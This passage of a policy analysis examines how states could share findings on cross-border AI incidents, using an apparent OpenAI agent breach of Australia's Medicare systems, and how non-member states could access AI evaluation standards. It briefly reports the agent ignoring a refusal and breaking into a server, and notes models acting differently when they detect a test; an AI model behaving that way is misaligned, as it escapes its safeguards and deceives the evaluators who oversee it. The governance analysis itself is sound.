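Once the authority has findings, it needs a safe way to share them. The consent rule in the 1998 agreement reassures companies, but a company that fears a foreign fine will refuse consent. A law that permits sharing without consent would be more reliable, but every member would have to pass one, and companies might report less.

Limits on how the findings are used could make either rule easier to accept. The receiving government could use them to repair systems and prevent a repeat, but would need the sender's permission to use them in a case seeking penalties. Australia would give up some possible evidence, but it may be willing to, since it already expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

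The sixth step is a reasoned reply, even if the authority refuses the request. A public reply puts pressure on the authority and lets other governments learn from the case, while a confidential one can include details that would help an attacker if published. The authority could send the full version to the government that asked and publish a short one. Members should also publish each year the number of requests, refusals and late replies. Competition authorities didn't do this routinely, so the OECD had to use surveys to find out how often they had used positive comity.

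If the reply is unsatisfactory, the asking state remains free to act under its own law. The drafters have to decide whether it should wait for the reply before acting. Waiting avoids two investigations of the same event and gives the other state a reason to investigate. But evidence gets older, and the company may use the time to prepare its defence. A pause for a fixed period, which the asking state can end at any time by giving its reasons, would limit these drawbacks.

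In 2026 Australia had few powers over AI incidents that it could agree not to use. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and for a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until it passes, Australia can do little more than complain publicly or restrict the company's products.

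### What Australia could offer in return

Australia has no frontier developer, so it could rarely reciprocate by investigating an Australian company, but it could supply evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation of the government's systems, and an American investigator could use the server's records to check whether OpenAI's account was complete.

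Australia could also promise to pause penalties while an American authority investigates. Washington has criticised Australia's rules for technology companies, including its ban on social media for children under 16, so the promise would have some value to the American government as well as to OpenAI.

Australia may have more to offer later. According to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, the Australian government wants leading AI companies to build data centres in the country, including some that train and run frontier models. If an agent running in one of them harmed people in the United States, Australia would receive requests as well as make them.

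### Which delays would have been shorter

Suppose OpenAI had been under the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, starting from 12 August, and its notice had gone to an office that could reach senior officials within a day.

| Stage | What happened | With a deadline and a contact office |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | 54 days |
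| From the record to the notice | 29 days | 5 days |
| From the notice to the prime minister's office | 9 days | 1 day |
| Total | 92 days | 60 days |

Senior officials would have known about a month sooner. The longest delay would not have changed, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach. Better monitoring of agents could have shortened that delay, and that is a matter for a safety standard. Services Australia could also have detected the intrusion on its own server.

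The whole saving comes from the first step, and Australia could get it from a reporting duty and a well-run contact office, without positive comity. The other six steps would have affected what happened after September, when Australia had been told about the breach but had no independent account of OpenAI's part in it.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The best-known intergovernmental arrangement for AI incidents covers only the first step. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on it in Washington in September 2026, and the White House published the American text as a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the fact sheet includes a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments have described the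 dialogue.

The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, which would probably exclude something like the Medicare breach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

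Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but warned against illusions about their differences.

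Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the agreement on military decisions also rules out autonomous AI in major military actions.

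BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but doesn't explain what the guardrails are. Neither Xi's reported remarks nor Bessent's mention them, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, though according to the Chinese account, both governments promised greater cooperation on AI. None of these accounts describes a separate session of the dialogue or any use of the channel. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

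### Why notification is less than comity

The other government would learn from a warning through the channel that something had happened, but it would have no agreed way to request an investigation and no claim to a reply with reasons. Australia was in much the same position after 10 September. It had OpenAI's notice and an offer of a briefing, but no American authority had committed to checking the company's account.

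A notice can still be valuable between rivals. If an American company's AI agent accidentally enters a Chinese power grid, a quick warning may stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack, while an investigation that takes months would come too late to help. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

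Each government would also find it hard to rely on the other's findings. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American report that clears an American developer, especially if the intrusion looked like espionage. A modest addition would give each government the right to send written questions after a notice and get a reasoned reply by a fixed date. That is consistent with Kratsios's position, since each government would apply its own law and no international body would be involved.

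### How the procedure could fail

The American government can't warn Australia about an incident that OpenAI hasn't reported to it. Triolo said the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.

Most countries are probably some way from this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses public information to assess 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample doesn't represent the world, and an arrangement can exist on paper without working.

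Definitions also leave gaps. The World Internet Conference defines an incident by its consequences, such as injury, infringement of rights or loss of property. The Medicare breach caused few of these, so a law using this definition might not cover it.

Companies in Australia still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says the government should "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty, though some headlines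 described mandatory reporting as settled.

Australia's planned law would go further by requiring rapid notification from all frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A developer that operates only abroad could still cause harm in Australia without having to report it.

The second weakness is a lack of authorities with real powers. Data protection regulators have dealt with foreign AI companies for longer, and their experience offers some evidence of this. Italy's regulator blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. But one of its officials told a conference covered by IAPP (2025), a privacy professionals' association, that it could do little more once the company had denied that European privacy law applied to it. IAPP also cites a newspaper's finding that Ireland had collected only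 a small fraction of its privacy fines over five years, though this partly reflects slow appeals rather than weak powers, because companies often challenge fines in court.

No comparable figures seem to exist for AI incidents. The most useful measures would be whether an authority can compel a developer to hand over its logs, how many technical investigators it has, how long it takes to answer a foreign request, and what share of its penalties it collects.

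Secrecy can block a request even when both governments want to cooperate. Australia itself has withheld the full report of its rapid review, apparently for national security reasons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work between rivals may make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They consider shared protocols and verification methods the most suitable areas for cooperation.

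An incident form and a common severity scale are shared protocols of this kind, and even rivals could agree on them. Exact details of how an agent broke into a server are much more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A government could likewise share the fix for a weakness and withhold the details of the attack.

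Finally, reciprocity is weak when one side has no AI developers. Competition authorities could expect companies on both sides to cause harm occasionally, but a state with frontier AI developers would receive nearly all the AI requests and do nearly all the work. The harmed state holds the records of the damaged system, which gives it more to offer in return than the ordinary victim of a foreign cartel has. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach from its own records before Australia had noticed anything.

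### Requests from non-participants

A coalition could accept requests only from its members. That would keep the workload down, reward states for joining and limit the procedure to governments that have accepted its confidentiality rules. It would also exclude many of the states least able to investigate incidents themselves.

Accepting requests from any state seems better than limiting them to members, because a request creates no duty to investigate. If an American model helps shut down hospitals in a non-participating state, the same weakness may threaten hospitals in member states, so members have their own reason to hear about it. Competition authorities received very few requests, which suggests that accepting them from any state needn't overwhelm the authorities that handle them, though AI incidents may be more common than cartel cases.

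The main risk is misuse. A government could file requests to embarrass a rival or to learn how its models work. Members could reduce this risk with three rules:

- Every request uses the same form and meets the same standard of evidence, whoever sends it.
- Every government receives a reasoned reply and any repair that it needs.
- Confidential findings go only to governments that have accepted the limits on their use.

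States without enough experts would still struggle to write a good request. An AI safety institute in a member state could help them describe the incident and preserve the evidence. China would be an awkward case for a coalition of American allies, since the United States would probably want to handle Chinese requests through the bilateral channel. A request should keep its deadlines when it moves to that channel, so that the transfer doesn't become a way to refuse it without saying so.

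### A binding duty to investigate

Under a comity arrangement, the state that holds the evidence can refuse to share it. A treaty could require cooperation in the most serious incidents, as the Chicago Convention of 1944 does for civil aviation. When an aircraft from one member state has an accident in another that involves death, serious injury or signs of a serious technical defect, the state where it happened must open an inquiry. It must also let the aircraft's home state send observers, and must send that state the findings.

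An AI version would have to reverse the roles, because much of the evidence is with the developer rather than at the site of the damage. The frontier AI state would investigate, and the harmed state would send observers. The clause on technical defects is worth copying. The Medicare breach injured nobody, but the agent ignored a refusal and broke into a server, which shows a serious defect in its safeguards.

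| | Positive comity | Binding duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state with the evidence refuse? | Yes, with reasons | Not above the threshold |
| New law needed | Little, unless the authority lacks powers | A treaty and domestic legislation |
| Incidents covered | Any that a government thinks worth a request | Only those in the treaty's definition |
| Main way to avoid it | Decline, or reply late | Define incidents narrowly, or investigate superficially |

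The binding version would most help states without influence, which can't offer favours in return. It would also give governments a reason to hire investigators before an accident happens. But an unwilling government could comply by opening an inquiry and finding nothing. Observers would help only if they could see the developer's records, which a frontier AI state may want to keep secret.

The main states also show little sign of accepting such a duty. The European Commission withdrew its binding version of positive comity for lack of experience with the voluntary one, and governments have even less experience with AI incidents. The Trump administration's opposition to global governance makes an early treaty even less likely.

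Governments may be able to agree sooner on a narrower commitment that binds them to send notices and answer requests by fixed deadlines but leaves investigation voluntary. Under this commitment, Australia would have received an answer from an American authority, though possibly a refusal. If refusals became common in serious cases, the published replies would show which governments were refusing and why, and other states could use them to argue for a duty to investigate.

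## Giving non-participants access to the standards

A state that can't make a foreign authority investigate an AI incident can still try to prevent one by applying a coalition's safety standards at home. Applying the standards is usually harder than downloading them.

### Four kinds of access

To use a standard properly, a state needs access to

- the text,
- the skill and equipment to apply it,
- the models it covers and the results of members' tests, and
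- the meetings where members revise it.

Publishing a standard gives non-participating states only its text. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI safety institutes, issued *Best Practice* in July 2026. This guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers of the model under test. Anyone can download it, and the network expects governments outside its membership to need such tests too.

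Following the guidance takes skill. Evaluators should divide their test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves, 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Using the same questions to adjust the prompts and produce the score is one of the most common and serious mistakes. Evaluators should also compare the automatic grader's marks with human marks on a sample, read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test, and keep complete logs.

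The document leaves out some of the hardest parts of testing. It doesn't cover building an evaluation, interpreting the results, testing AI agents, or trying to break a model's safeguards. It also leaves open whether cheaper tests that use less compute count as good practice, which a poorly funded evaluator would most want to know.

The text of the standards also does not give anyone access to the models. Any customer can send questions to a commercial model, but some tests require access to its internal workings or permission to retrain it. Developers have reason to limit this kind of access because it also makes theft and tampering easier. Britain's institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A health ministry in another country may have only the access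 its contract provides.

The network's members also decide what future guidance will cover. If a method works badly in a language that none of them uses, they may never find out.

Some of the five routes below give a state more than the text of the standards. They run roughly from the least commitment to the most, though they overlap and greater commitment doesn't always mean higher costs.

| Route | Conditions | Main cost | Benefit | Typical failure |
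|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral adoption | None | Officials' time | A rule in force quickly | Nobody can check compliance |
| Adherent status | Apply the members' rules and pass an inspection | A national monitoring office | Members accept the state's own test results | The state has few results to offer |
| Acceptance of members' results | Agree to recognise them | Staff who can interpret them | Tests the state couldn't run itself | The tested product differs from the one in use |
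| Joint testing | An invitation, and something to contribute | Specialists' time | Skill, and tests that fit local needs | Better methods, but no verdict on the model in use |
| Full accession | The members' consent | A permanent institute | A say in revisions | The work costs more than a small state gains |

### Unilateral adoption

A government can write a published standard into its own law without permission. The OECD notes that most countries in its chemical safety system copy its test methods into national regulations with few changes. The methods are free online, so countries outside the system can copy them too.

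AI standards will probably need more frequent revision than chemical tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the institutes plan further guidance on AI agents, so a law that copied the July text would soon be incomplete. A law that required the latest version would stay up to date, but it would let the network change a country's rules without a vote in its parliament. A reasonable compromise is to let the national regulator adopt each new version by public notice, after checking that it suits the country.

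Adopting a standard achieves little if nobody can check compliance. The supplier will test its own model and report that it meets the standard, and the ministry will have no good way to find errors in the report.

### Adherent status and the Mutual Acceptance of Data

Chemical safety has a well-developed route for non-members. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must first test its effects on health and the environment, which costs about €21.5 million. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, the company needs only one set of tests, because if the laboratory follows the OECD's test methods and its rules on good laboratory practice, the other participating countries must accept the data.

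Each government still assesses the data and decides whether the pesticide is safe enough for its own people. Under a similar AI agreement, a state could agree to use another state's test results without agreeing that the model was safe.

OECD members created the system in 1981 and opened it to other countries in 1997. The OECD describes the steps for a non-member:

1. The government declares provisional adherence. From then on it must accept data from OECD members and full adherents, but they don't have to accept its data.
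2. It sets up a programme to monitor its laboratories. Its officials can attend the working group's meetings and training courses, and observe inspections in other countries.
3. Three experts visit to inspect the programme and report to the working group.
4. If the working group approves, the OECD Council can invite the country to become a full adherent. Everyone in the system must then accept its data.

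Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full adherents to the system, with the same rights and obligations as OECD members. The OECD also evaluates members' monitoring programmes and inspects them again every ten years. Other countries don't have to accept a member's data until the first evaluation is complete.

A country has access to the training and meetings before full adherence, when it needs them most. The weak point is that acceptance is one-way until the country is inspected. Foreign companies benefit immediately, but the country's own laboratories have to wait, and they could wait indefinitely if it never finishes its monitoring programme.

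The OECD puts the net benefit of its whole chemical safety programme at about €309 million a year, nearly all of it from tests that companies don't have to repeat. Pesticides account for about two-thirds, and OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how the estimate works. Companies launched an average of 11 new pesticides a year, each in about 3.5 regions of the world. Using industry surveys, the OECD assumed that without the system each additional region would refuse 35% of the data. The avoided cost is therefore

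11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 35% = €207 million.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 35% share, which nobody can observe while the system exists. If the true share were 10%, the saving on pesticides would be €59 million, still several times the programme's yearly cost of about €8.4 million. The OECD considers its assumption cautious, and its estimate leaves out the value of selling products sooner.

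The estimate doesn't show how much of the benefit goes to non-members. Most of the savings go to companies that sell in several regions, so a country without a chemical industry gains mainly by getting data its regulators might otherwise lack.

### Accepting members' results: the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is a shared standard for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. Governments that use it have an arrangement with two classes of participant. Authorising participants issue certificates for products that pass, and consuming participants recognise those certificates without issuing their own.

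A state can join Common Criteria as a consuming participant, without a testing scheme of its own. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) lists 36 participants as of August 2025 and 18 certificate-issuing schemes as of March 2023, the last count. Recent consuming participants include Bangladesh, Jordan, Ukraine and Cyprus. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority explains that by joining, the country agreed to recognise certificates for products and for protection profiles, which are lists of security requirements for a type of product.

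States can also change class without leaving the arrangement. Poland joined as a consumer in December 2018 and began to issue certificates in February 2023. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency saw little demand for certificates and thought that checking individual products had become less relevant to security. New Zealand also stopped, to match the effort it was putting in.

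Consuming participants can still influence the standard. Britain said it would keep working on protection profiles after it stopped issuing certificates, and the technical groups that write these profiles publish drafts for public comment. An AI coalition could easily copy this arrangement, which would give states without laboratories at least some access to revisions.

A state can also accept another state's rules as a whole. Under regulatory equivalence, a regulator decides that foreign rules achieve the same result as its own, even if they work differently, and treats a company that complies with them as complying with its own. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, including cases where several countries adopt the same standard.

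Equivalence is attractive to a small regulator because it requires a legal comparison rather than a laboratory. But the foreign rules may not cover the harm that matters at home. A health ministry that treated California's S.B. 53 as equivalent to its own rules would learn very little about medical errors, because the law deals mostly with catastrophes. The regulator would also have to repeat the comparison whenever either set of rules changed.

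### Why AI test results are harder to accept

Common Criteria certificates remain valid for five years, but an AI certificate could be out of date within weeks because developers change models after testing. For example, a hospital that had tested Fable 5 before its suspension in June 2026 would have regained access to a model with a new filter that blocked more harmless requests.

Even an unchanged model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Cloud companies may run a compressed version or limit how much text the model can process at once, and according to the network's guidance, the difference in capability can be material. A useful certificate would have to name the version, provider, settings and safeguards, and lapse when any of them changed significantly.

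Test methods are also immature. MAD can oblige countries to accept data because its laboratories follow detailed common methods, but the institutes' network has agreed mostly on general principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight, such as setting clear objectives, reporting uncertainty and describing each evaluation separately. At that point, the members had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, or which tests evaluators should run first when money is short.

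Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and evaluators can't rule this out just because a model's output doesn't mention the test. For now, requiring states to consider another state's AI test results seems reasonable, but requiring them to rely on those results would be premature.

Some AI tests have to stay secret. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct answers to dangerous questions. A state outside the coalition may therefore have to accept a result without seeing the test that produced it.

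### Joint testing and the network of institutes

Joint testing avoids some of these problems because each participant sees how the others work. The largest example is the institutes' network, which its ten members founded in November 2024. They had run three joint exercises by mid-2025.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024. They gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, three public tests: school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. They used two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called, technical staff met weekly and recorded choices such as how random and how long the model's answers could be. These records let members discuss how differences in method affected the results.

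Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). They also led the third, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The published participant lists for both exercises include every member except the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers.

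All three exercises aimed to improve methods rather than certify a model. Members had agreed on eight principles by February 2026. One of them, on the same subject as the second exercise, is that evaluators should consider testing safeguards in more than one language or culture because they may work differently across them. This is useful to a country whose language gets little attention from developers, but the country can't learn from it whether a particular model is safe to use.

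The network changed its name and Britain became its coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that Britain would publish best practice for evaluating models that July. The guidance appeared on time, when members met in Seoul, and Australia posted it on 24 July (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026)).

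Members published related advice alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about which results to share, and France's about priorities when resources are limited. France's advice is particularly useful to a poor country. The institute suggests first deciding which results would change the next step, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

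Kendall also said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from Britain's institute. The network could meet some of this demand by inviting outsiders to join its exercises as guests. They would learn by working beside experienced testers, which is hard to replace with a document or course from either the network or China. In return, they could offer, for example, speakers of languages that no member institute can test well.

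Larger partnerships cost more. Canada's institute signed a $1 million agreement with Britain's in July 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. That agreement funds alignment research, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of joint tests.

### Full accession

The ten founders were still the only members in July 2026. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting doesn't explain how another state could join. Australia and Kenya are members but have no frontier developers, so hosting one can't be a requirement in practice.

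The network could publish conditions for joining, modelled on the older systems. A new state might begin as an observer with access to training, as in MAD, and become a full member after a visit from experts. The network could also follow the Common Criteria and create a separate class for states that want to use results but don't plan to test models. Without such a class, many states would have to build an institute before they could get any help with testing.

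Full members can help choose the subjects of future guidance and shape its text. Membership doesn't guarantee access to other members' confidential results, because the network is non-binding. Membership also requires permanent staff, and New Zealand's decision to stop issuing certificates shows that even a rich country may find full participation not worth the effort.

### A foreign model in the hospitals of a middle-income country

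Suppose a middle-income country has no testing institute. Its public hospitals use a foreign model to summarise patients' records and suggest what doctors should check next. Some of this work is in a national language in which the developer rarely tests it. The health ministry wants to know whether the hospitals should keep using the model.

Based on the OECD's figures for its chemical safety meetings, sending one delegate to a two-day meeting costs about €3,070, including travel, staff time and preparation. The other figures are assumptions: €50,000 a year for a technical specialist, €25 an hour for a doctor or official, and the amounts of work in the table.

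| Route | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral adoption | 400 hours to write the July guidance into hospital purchasing rules | €10,000 once |
| Adherent status | Three inspectors; two delegates at two meetings | €162,000 a year |
| Acceptance of members' results | Half of one specialist's time; one delegate at one meeting | €28,000 a year |
| Joint testing | Two specialists for three months; doctors' time; two delegates at two meetings | €47,000 for the first test |
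| Full accession | 15 specialists; €250,000 for computing and model access; three delegates at three meetings | €1.03 million a year |

If the country adopted the standards unilaterally, the ministry could require the supplier to report which version of the system it tested, in which languages, and how uncertain the results were. The report might show that nobody had tested the system in the national language, but it wouldn't show whether the supplier's tests were any good.

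An adherent status like MAD's, if the network offered one, would bring this country little benefit for the effort. The monitoring office it would require helps a country's laboratories get their results accepted abroad, but this country has no AI laboratories and wants to use results rather than supply them.

If the ministry accepted a member institute's results, it would get expert findings at a modest cost, such as whether outsiders can easily break the model's safeguards. But the institute may have tested the model in English and without the hospitals' own software, and a good score on a cybersecurity test doesn't show that the model will flag a patient's drug allergy.

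Joint testing fits the problem best. With help from an experienced institute, local doctors would write 500 questions based on realistic cases. The evaluators would use 100 to adjust the prompts and settings and keep the other 400 for scoring. The network's usual split would leave fewer for scoring, but the network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb.

Tests with few questions give imprecise results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of the industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is too wide to show that a model that answers 87 correctly is better. With 400 questions and the same share of correct answers, the interval would be about 79% to 86%.

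The €47,000 consists of

- €25,000 for the specialists,
- €12,300 for meetings,
- €6,250 for writing the questions, at half an hour each,
- €2,000 for running the model and the automatic grader, and
- €1,000 for two doctors to mark the same sample of 200 answers, as a check on the grader.

Before the test, the ministry should decide which errors would make it stop using the model. It should also require the supplier to announce model changes and not to train on the test questions. Repeating the test after an update would cost much less, perhaps €5,000, because the ministry could reuse the questions.

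Full accession would cost more than twenty times as much as the first joint test. That is hard to justify for one hospital model, but an institute could also test models used in schools, banks and government offices, and neighbouring countries with a common language could share an institute. Until such an institute exists, the ministry's best choice is probably to combine a joint test with members' published results, for about €75,000 in the first year.

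### Hazardous tests and tiered disclosure

Wider access could also do harm. Hazardous test questions and answers could leak to criminals. Developers that have seen the questions can train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, and a government that wants to hide a dangerous model could learn what inspectors look for.

The usual reply is tiered disclosure, which means giving different audiences different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes three:

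- The public gets the purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty and limits of an evaluation. For a hazardous test, it gets a description of the questions, possibly with artificial examples, but not the questions themselves.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, may get more sensitive results under suitable controls.
- The developer may get detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to repair.

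This answers most of the objection, because the outsiders in the hospital example need to know which version the institute tested, what it concluded and what they should do about it, not the hazardous material. General methods also give little help to developers trying to evade the tests. For example, a developer would gain far less from knowing that evaluators keep some questions secret than from seeing those questions.

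ISED expects that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to stop developers from training on it. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. An institute could let visiting experts inspect a random sample of the questions in a secure room, so that they could judge the quality of the test without taking a copy.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network of AI safety institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Deciding case by case allows for unforeseen risks, but outsiders can't plan around it. A published default for each category, with exceptions the institute has to explain, would be easier to rely on.

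The hardest decision is whom to trust with sensitive details. The Canadian post cites the network's own members as an example of government institutions that could receive details of successful attacks on safeguards. If institutes trusted only members, all other governments would get just the public version, even those that are careful with secrets. Members that want to use access as leverage might prefer this.

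A fairer rule would give access to any government body with secure storage, vetted staff and a specific need for the information. Some states wouldn't meet these conditions for years. A member institute could run the sensitive tests for them, send them the conclusions, and warn them when a later version of the model makes those conclusions out of date.

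## What states outside a coalition can do

A government outside a coalition can apply the members' standards at home, but it may also want a say in the rules or access to models and chips that members control. It can join a rival body, pool resources with states in the same position, bargain with one frontier AI state at a time, or press for rules at the United Nations. The times in this table are rough judgements based on how long similar steps have taken.

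| Course | What it yields | Main cost | How soon | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a rival body | Training, and a say in rules not yet written | Dependence on the leading member | A year or two for training, longer for standards | Members adopt the leader's rules unchanged |
| Pool resources | Better tests, stronger bargaining, perhaps a model | Money, and slow joint decisions | A year for tests, several for a model | Each partner waits for another to pay |
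| Bargain bilaterally | Access to a model, chips or test results | Concessions, for access that may not last | Weeks or months | Access ends without notice or reasons |
| Press at the UN | A hearing, and perhaps shared definitions | Diplomats' time | Years | Frontier AI states ignore the results |

A state can take several of these courses at once. Indonesia signed the treaty for China's new AI organisation in July 2026, and it also deals with American organisations, though it has not joined Pax Silica.

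### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai (Pandaily, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, 2025). No country formally announced that it would join until 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong.

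China's foreign ministry said on 9 November that 38 countries had become founding members of WAICO, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. States that signed after the ceremony therefore also count as founders. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. China accounts for a large part of both and is the only member that clearly builds frontier AI.

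The agreement's aims are broad. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance and guides AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its three main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

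A harmonised technical standard could be a safety standard, such as a shared test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. It could also be a data format that lets one country's software read another's files. The published summaries mention no test method, risk threshold or reporting deadline, so the members apparently still have to write any safety standards they want. According to BRICS Africa Channel, the conference statement also commits WAICO to respecting national sovereignty. An organisation with that commitment is unlikely to inspect its members' developers.

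This is a serious drawback for a state that wants safer models now. But a state that joins early may be able to influence the first standards, whereas outsiders had little part in writing the guidance that the network of AI safety institutes has already agreed on.

### Whether WAICO is operating

By late 2026 WAICO had a treaty but was apparently not yet operating. The day after the signing, China's foreign ministry promised to get it running as soon as possible, Xinhua reported. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later the ministry presented the vote as a sign of China's commitment to setting up WAICO and promised to keep working to bring it into operation.

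Russia's government also accepted the agreement in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the news agency Tatar-Inform. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records which states have joined. More ratifications, a budget and a permanent staff would show that WAICO is making progress. If it has none of these by the end of 2027, a government that joined for practical help should seek that help elsewhere.

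### What China offers

At the July conference, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine also lists cooperation centres with regional associations and help for 30 countries to adopt a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU.

The training is useful but modest in scale. If 1,000 places a year were spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, each country would get seven or eight. That might be enough to staff a small testing team if the courses taught testing, so a government should check what the courses cover before counting them as help with safety.

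A state should also ask whether it has to join WAICO to get these places. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, says they are for developing countries, not just members. Many Chinese models are also available to people in non-member states because they are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anybody can download and run the model.

Access to advanced chips would be a stronger reason to join, but China is short of them itself. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as limiting safety testing as well as the training and running of models. China may therefore find it hard to offer members much computing capacity.

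### Supporters and critics

WAICO's supporters stress representation. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as a response to the Global South's call, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan says it could become a leading institution in global AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

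Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization have a reasonable case for joining. Many have no place in the institutes' network or the G7, and China's foreign ministry has said it welcomes more countries. Ethiopia's government, for example, gave digital transformation and new partnerships as its reasons for joining (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). These are sensible goals for a country with no frontier developers, but they have little to do with safety standards.

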